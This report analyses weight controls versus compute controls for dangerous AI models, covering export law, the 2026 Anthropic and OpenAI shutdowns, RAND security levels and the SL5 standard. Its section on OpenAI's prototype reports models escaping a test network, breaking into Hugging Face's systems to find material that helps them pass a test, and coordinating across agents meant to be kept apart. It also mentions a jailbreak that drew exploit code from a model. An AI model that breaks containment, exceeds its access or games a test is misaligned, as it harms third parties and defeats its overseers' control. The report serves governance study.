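# Controlling model weights or controlling compute once a dangerous AI model exists

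## Model weights, the computers that run them, and the two kinds of control

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest models have a trillion or more. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Running the model also requires software and many fast chips, mostly in data centres, to carry out the arithmetic. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

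There are two ways to try to stop the use of a dangerous model, such as one that could help a small group design a pathogen. Weight controls determine who can hold, copy or move the file of weights, and compute controls determine who can use the chips that run the model.

### Training and inference

AI models use compute at two stages, training and inference. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. During inference, the finished model answers users' questions with its weights fixed, and each question requires new computation. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models give a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that inference already used most of the world's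 AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about as much compute for inference in 2025 as for research and training combined.

Training and inference differ even more in cost than in compute. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two of the strongest models of that time. It put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are word fragments, about four to every three words). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training and doesn't need the data or the research behind it. They need only chips for inference and the model's architecture, the layout that determines how the weights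 are combined. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights file.

How big the file is follows from a simple rule, which Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* gives as

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte has eight bits. A model with a trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, takes up 10¹² × 8 ÷ 8 = 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. At 16 bits it would be two terabytes. Developers often go the other way and round the numbers to 4 bits, a step called quantisation, which halves the file at some cost in accuracy. Running the model takes more memory than storing it, since the chips must also keep track of the conversation so far. For Qwen3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, Raschka calculates about 14.9 gibibytes (binary gigabytes) of weights at 16 bits and another 4.5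 for a conversation of some 32,000 tokens.

### Copies and chips

One terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying leaves the original in place, with no record in it that a copy exists, so nobody can count or recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, concludes that no one can roll back all the copies of a model after public download. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined user can find a re-upload or use a copy stored earlier. Licence terms are little more effective. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's downloadable models were used in Chinese military work although their licence forbade it.

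In the summer of 2026, Microsoft (2026) and other technology companies published a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone may download. The think tank CEPA reported that the signatories included NVIDIA, Meta and IBM, and that OpenAI joined days later. The companies concede that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Supporters and opponents of open weights agree on this, but they dispute whether it is justified by the benefits of private use on one's own machines, research, and freedom from dependence on a few suppliers.

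The alternative is a hosted model, which people use over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off abusers, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can also remove its safety training by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples they choose.

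Chips differ from weights in that a chip busy with one person's job cannot do another's at the same time, and whoever has the chip can unplug it. Chips also come from few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), most developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all the compute they use.

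Compute is hard to control because the same chips have many uses. The five developers of leading models with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to cloud customers, smaller language models, biology, image generation and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Cutting off a dangerous model's compute is therefore harder than deleting a file, because a government has to identify which chips are running the model.

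### Why compute looked governable

The usual case for compute controls comes from Sastry and colleagues, who compared compute on four properties with the other inputs to AI and with the trained model.

| Property | What it means for AI chips | Rating for compute | Rating for a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large clusters fill whole data centres and draw tens of megawatts | High | Low |
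| Excludability | Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | An inspector can count chips and measure their speed | High | Low |
| Concentrated supply | A handful of firms design and make them | High | High |

The last cell for the trained model refers to the supply of original models, which is concentrated because only a few organisations can train a leading one. The rating does not apply to copies, which anyone with the file can supply.

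The figures for ownership and manufacture show that the supply of compute is at least as concentrated as it was in 2024. The other three properties hold best for a training run on tens of thousands of chips, which Sastry and colleagues chiefly had in mind, and less well for a single copy of a model. They wrote that individual copies run on relatively little compute (perhaps a few dozen chips), that it would be extremely difficult to find out which computers were running them, and that compute controls would work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are readily available. They also noted that harm need not grow with the size of a deployment, since a pathogen designed on a small system can spread as far as one designed on a large one. They concluded that governments had to regulate the development of models as well as their use.

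Work since then has mostly confirmed the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, found that most are designed for training. It adds that regulators can still tell training jobs from inference jobs by their patterns of computation, but that this may get harder as the two grow more alike. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on running models. Fifteen rely on technology that a major commercial provider already has in production, but Ansari limits this finding to cases where the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills. Ansari finds none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, though a second rater who scored seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five.

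Several authors have proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are, as banks must. This is fairly easy for training, because the customers are large, few and committed to long jobs. It is harder for inference, which involves a very large number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and monitoring them means looking into what private users ask. Ansari also stresses that open-weight models weaken any scheme that relies on the big cloud companies, because people can run such models elsewhere.

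A cloud company can still act against a customer it has identified. Sastry and colleagues compared this to shutting down the servers behind an illegal drug market whose owners remain anonymous. They also described a more drastic measure, a chip that would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed its digital licence. They thought this was warranted only where the expected harm was extremely high, because attackers could use it to disrupt ordinary computing and governments could abuse it.

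### Why limits on training come too late

Most existing rules on compute concern training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari compared these and the emerging British rules and found that none imposes obligations on inference.

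A threshold of this kind can detect someone training a new model, but anyone who has a copy of a finished model has no reason to do another large training run. A threshold low enough to detect a few dozen chips would also catch a large part of ordinary business. One of the more targeted ideas in Sastry and colleagues' paper has the same weakness. It would restrict the connections between chips so that nobody could link thousands of them into a training cluster. A group of chips below the limit would keep its fast internal connections, so a copied model small enough to fit inside the group would still run there.

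Checks at the time of training can also miss a danger that appears afterwards. Goemans (2026), with co-authors from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argued that rules tied to the trained model become less effective as more progress comes from other sources, such as letting a model compute for longer on each question or improving the tools and software around it. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise warns that heavier use of inference could undermine training thresholds.

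Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are useful only for slowing down others who would build an equivalent from scratch, and they become less useful over time. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) observes that reproducing a demonstrated ability gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and shows how this steadily enlarges the set of actors who find it worth the price. Weight controls also become less useful over time, since even perfect protection of a file achieves less once someone else can afford to train an equivalent model.

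### Three situations and four questions

The effect of either kind of control depends on who already has the weights. In the simplest case, one organisation holds them and everyone else uses the model through that organisation's servers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an example from June 2026, when the US government issued a directive about Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the model's launch. Because only Anthropic held the weights, the government had to issue its order to only one company.

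Matters are harder when a few outsiders have obtained a copy through theft or a leak but the general public has not. It may still make sense to hunt for the copies and guard the original so that no more get out. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The weights may not stay with a few outsiders, since any one of them can post the file online.

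In the third situation, the weights are public, as with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026 (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026). RAND researchers write that securing particular copies then has no further value. Running the model may still be difficult. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open-weight models take resources and expertise to run, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors.

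Four questions help to judge a measure in each situation. The first is how many people it must reach. One company can decide to withdraw a model it hosts, but recalling a public model would require everyone with a copy to agree, and no list of those people exists. A compute control must reach the owners of chips. A handful of firms own most of the world's computing capacity, and an unknown number of owners hold the rest.

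How fast a measure acts also matters. A host can cut off all its users within hours, while export rules on chips affect future purchases and leave chips already sold running.

Control measures also differ in whether anyone can undo or repeat them. A host can restore a model it withdrew by mistake, and a cloud company can bar one customer today and another tomorrow. But guarding a weights file has to succeed every time, because one failure may be permanent.

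Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure may overstate how well American export controls work, because it leaves out smuggled chips and whatever Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Other researchers estimate that over 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, though with wide uncertainty.

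## Two shutdowns in 2026 of models whose weights were in one place

In the summer of 2026, two companies shut down models whose weights nobody else held. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, after an order from the US government. OpenAI took a research prototype out of service in July, after the prototype broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs one of the main sites for sharing AI models.

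### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive computer security work.

Three days later, on June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". For individuals, a foreign person in US export law is roughly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore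 covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every user in the world, Americans included. Its other models kept running.

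Anthropic shut out Americans because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed the order, explains the difficulty. A new user gives an email address and fills in a form that doesn't ask about citizenship. The company also sees the user's IP address, which indicates their location, but an ordinary VPN can disguise it. Knowing the location would not have been enough, because the order applied even to a foreign engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An American user could also pass the answers on to anyone.

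Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users on short notice. With a few months' warning, it might have found a way, such as checking identity documents as banks do, but that would have meant asking hundreds of millions of people for them.

### A disputed danger

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but he gave no evidence for it. Officials were apparently alarmed by a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

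Accounts of what happened next differ. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort against what amounted to a cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, that it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

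Anthropic later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities, and several weaker ones found them too, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has given less public evidence for its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

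If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown took little away from hackers. Withdrawing a hosted model removes only the capabilities that other available models lack, and defenders lose those capabilities too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss affected allied countries that had relied on the models for their own cyber defence.

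### How access came back

More than 80 security executives and experts, some of them from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's terms, which cover the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Its users were few and known, and once the government had approved an organisation, it no longer had to ask about the nationality of its employees. The list avoided a nationality check that could not have been done overnight,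 but this approach works only when there are few enough customers to list.

Fable 5 stayed offline until Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. In over 99 per cent of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon reported. It hands blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, and it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and on July 1 Anthropic restored access. Because Fable 5 ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled or had contracts for, the new safeguard applied to all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model could have published a similar patch, but users could have ignored it.

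### Does using a hosted model count as an export?

An export control requires a company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main system for items with both civilian and military uses. BIS can also privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and Anthropic received one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. No earlier order had been as broad as the one to Anthropic.

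Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS regulations allow it to require a licence for items that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gives the military-intelligence ground some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using that ground against every foreign person in every country. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology.

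Even if both provisions were used soundly, the regulations would also have to cover the model, and letting a person use it would have to be an export.

The regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the weights fit this definition most clearly. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the company's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein also considers whether the model's answers could be covered. Code for a cyberattack might be information needed to use a controlled item, in which case each such answer to a foreigner would be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that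 the letter named the models but no particular outputs, and identified no controlled items that the outputs would help anyone build.

Commerce's broader position was that access to the running model is enough to count as an export. Under the regulations, a company exports something by sending it out of the country. It also exports technology or source code by "releasing" it to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Commerce's position therefore depends on whether using a model involves a release. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also written in three advisory opinions,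 in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that BIS still had them on its website.

Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can train a similar model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary programs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access to the model a release.

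In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence of this than the advisory opinions, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

Commerce's position also has some support. Congress appears to have accepted that BIS may define exports to include deemed exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, though under a different statute. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority for the June order plausible. But the text and BIS's past practice better support the view that an ordinary subscriber's use of Fable 5 was not an export. Commerce's case was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly, whom the order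 had the least need to cover.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Commerce lifted the requirement a week later.

### Published weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

However the courts treat hosted models, this branch of the law hardly applies to open-weight ones. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software and technology once they are "published", which includes posting them on a website open to the public (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). A developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download therefore needs no licence, wherever the downloads go. The Harvard Law Review essay raises the same exception as a possible defence for Anthropic, since the company had offered Fable 5 so widely. That defence looks harder to make, because Anthropic's customers had bought answers and never received the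 model.

The exception for published material does not cover some encryption software, or computer files that a machine tool can use to make the frame or receiver of a gun. BIS could in principle write a similar clause for model weights. It would bind American developers before a release but do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded.

The government had tried to control closed weights once before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips or the weights of the most capable models to any country. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS treated the weights as the valuable part of a model because outsiders can obtain the rest more easily. It controlled chips as well because they are used to make new weights.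 BIS also expected American companies to keep copies of their models in data centres abroad to serve foreign customers well, and wanted strict security there.

According to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), the control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could still move such weights without individual permission, except to places under an arms embargo. The National Law Review explains that, for other exporters, BIS would presume approval for the allied countries and refusal everywhere else. The rule did not cover published models, though it could cover a closed model built from an open one with a great deal of further training.

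BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. In May 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that Commerce had only begun the repeal and that the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS had still not formally removed the rule by the middle of 2026 but was not enforcing it.

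If the rule had been in force in June 2026, it would not have given Lutnick what he wanted. It governed where a company could send model weights, but the foreigners whom the June order shut out were using weights that stayed where they were. It would also have exempted most foreign staff, because it required no licence for regular employees of companies based in the United States or the allied countries.

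### Critics and defenders of the order

R Street's main objection is that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be, but they can do neither with a hosted model. The argument holds for sorting users, since nobody could police who saw an answer after it left the server. But it goes too far as an account of what happened, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the order shut the models down within hours of the letter.

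Critics also object to the procedure. R Street points out that other models on the market could do what had alarmed the government, yet Commerce put no similar control on them. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and some observers suspected that it had become a target. Just Security adds that the administration had promised to drop the Diffusion Rule as a burden on innovation, then imposed something broader on a single firm through a private letter. R Street also warns that foreign governments have now seen Washington cut off an American model overnight for reasons it need not disclose. This gives them a new reason to want their own models. That would work against the order's purpose, because each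 additional holder of capable weights would be another party that Washington couldn't control by letter.

Kessler defended the order before the House committee. He said that, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He did not accept that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also thought the order set a useful example. A June 2 executive order had asked developers to voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release, and S&P Global reported him saying that developers now knew BIS could restrict their models if they declined. There are signs that this influenced developers. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26, the day of the second letter, another developer announced it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request and with no formal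 order.

The critics object to a power with no published criteria, but few of them deny that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that a government should be able to do so through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure. The four members of Congress asked the department for its criteria, including what it had tested, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access.

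### OpenAI's prototype and Hugging Face

No government ordered the second shutdown. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, did most of the damage. The models got out of the test network and into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they looked for material that would help them pass the test.

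*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents (separate running instances of the models) made contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own analysis.

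OpenAI published the technical report it had promised in August. These are the main dates in its account.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The models enter parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack, source unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack touched OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about odd activity on its own network |
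| 20 | OpenAI connects its test with the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 23 | OpenAI reports all work with the prototype's model family shut down and the weights locked |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the prototype and of models derived from it |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

OpenAI realized that its own models were behind the attack a week after it ended. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its side, called in the FBI, and begun to reconstruct the events with open-weight models of its own. Wijk and colleagues date the decline of the attack to July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI's control over the weights did not help end the attack. The company concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

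On July 28 OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. According to the technical report, staff moved the model's checkpoints (versions of the weights saved at different stages of training) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from the places where researchers had kept them, and started to replace the encryption keys. OpenAI kept the weights, so it can reverse the decision. The further version that turned up on July 29 had been seeing little use. Even a company with sole possession of a model may have many copies of it and need several days to find them all. But OpenAI could search every place where a copy could be, which the victim of a theft cannot do.

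The outside assessment, published on August 26, mainly covers how the agents behaved between July 7 and 13. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, so the account of the shutdown relies on OpenAI's statements and on CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the assessment. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

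### Having the switch and knowing when to use it

Anthropic took less than seven hours to stop two models that it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI stopped the test soon after it looked into the alert, but took until July 23 to lock the weights of a prototype that only a few of its researchers used. OpenAI probably took longer partly because customers reach a commercial model through a few channels that the company manages centrally, whereas a research model may be running in many experiments at once. Neither company had to ask for outside help.

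Controlling compute would have added little in June. The government could have gone to the cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic, but cutting off that capacity would have stopped Anthropic's other models too. A letter to the one company with the weights was quicker and more precise.

In July OpenAI controlled both the weights and the chips. The models attacked Hugging Face while running on a substantial amount of OpenAI's inference compute, and the attack did not require the weights to leave OpenAI. Security that stops a file of about a terabyte from leaving a building does not necessarily catch the much smaller amount of traffic needed to operate someone else's servers remotely. OpenAI could stop the models because it had the weights and the chips, but for a week it did not know that it needed to.

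House members who proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that month cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Such a law would have addressed some of the complaints about June, when Commerce had to stretch export rules to cover a shutdown. It would not have shortened the week in July, because the department could not have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that nobody had yet traced to the company.

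## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard for guarding weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could stop their models in 2026 because nobody outside either company had the weights. How hard it is to protect weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Most people who discuss the problem use a scale that RAND published in 2024. It runs from security level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the highest-priority operations of the strongest states. Sella Nevo and five co-authors based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government information security specialists.

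### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The RAND team listed 38 methods an attacker could use to get at a model's weights, and found real cases for the vast majority. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. An attacker could also bribe staff, plant a spy among job applicants, tamper with equipment before it is delivered, or pick up the faint signals that computers leak while running. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. Some methods are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

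The team then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class was to succeed with it in a single operation, usually against an average technology company with basic protection. Each class has a matching security level, and a defence belongs in the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it stops. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond everyone except state-backed attackers, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them.

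| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a commercial cloud provider's guarded buildings |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on a few monitored servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
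| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over a hundred a year | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Central storage comes early because a company can't guard copies it has lost track of. Strong protection in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another, since an attacker could steal a forgotten copy from a weaker server.

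At SL3 the main concern is people who already have legitimate access. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many employees should have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND's partial solution is to let researchers use the weights only through a narrow program that can run or adjust the model but makes the file hard to copy. More people can then work with the model without being able to steal it easily.

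From SL4 upwards, RAND wants protection built into the hardware at the most sensitive points, rather than relying on ordinary software. The main example is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read them. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, though it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

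The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offered its lists as a rough guide and warned against treating them as a complete standard. It also concluded that nobody could reach SL5 at the time and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

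### The SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of the missing standard. The group is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force began in 2025 with around 40 people, as its co-leader Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, told a conference that May. A year later it had 100 people on its technical side alone, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, but add that this does not imply endorsement.

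The draft builds on a general catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and sets out only what a company must add or change for SL5. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), contains 43 controls in ten families. Many more will have to follow, since the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but putting up a shielded building or vetting hundreds of employees takes much longer. Chips take longest, because makers settle their security features years before the chips go on sale, and a customer who asks late can't influence the design.

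Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion, and a state's infrastructure. They want companies, by 2028 or 2029, to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to, but they don't ask companies to meet it now. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a finished model could therefore still rely on weaker protection for up to six months.

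### Inside an SL5 facility

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network can link several sites over lines that are encrypted twice, by devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw. It contains "weight enclaves", the only places where anything can read the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one facility. Code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there, so programmers can't try things out interactively. Most research, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves, takes place outside the enclaves but on the isolated network.

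Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, which is meant to hold even if every other defence fails. Transfers too large for this limit have to travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions.

The rules for the buildings come from those that American intelligence agencies apply to rooms for classified material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with shielding against radio signals, and the entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Staff are divided into five tiers according to what they can access, with stricter checks for each higher tier. Only people in the top tier may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present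 at all times.

Several parts of the SL5 design depend on technology or methods that don't exist yet, or on steps that a private company may be unable to take. For instance, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory separate and to check code, while SL5 would have the chip do this itself. Chipmakers' security guarantees also don't cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they don't know how to screen incoming training data reliably for hidden attacks. They also count an AI model that tries to smuggle itself out as an insider threat, but leave measures specific to it for later versions.

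For a model like Fable 5, the biggest limitation is that the public could not use it from such a network. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, and they expect such a company to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access. RAND had already exempted models in commercial use from full isolation and called for more research on how to protect them at SL5. One of its suggestions was to adapt the kind of locked-down device that banks use for encryption keys so that it could run AI models.

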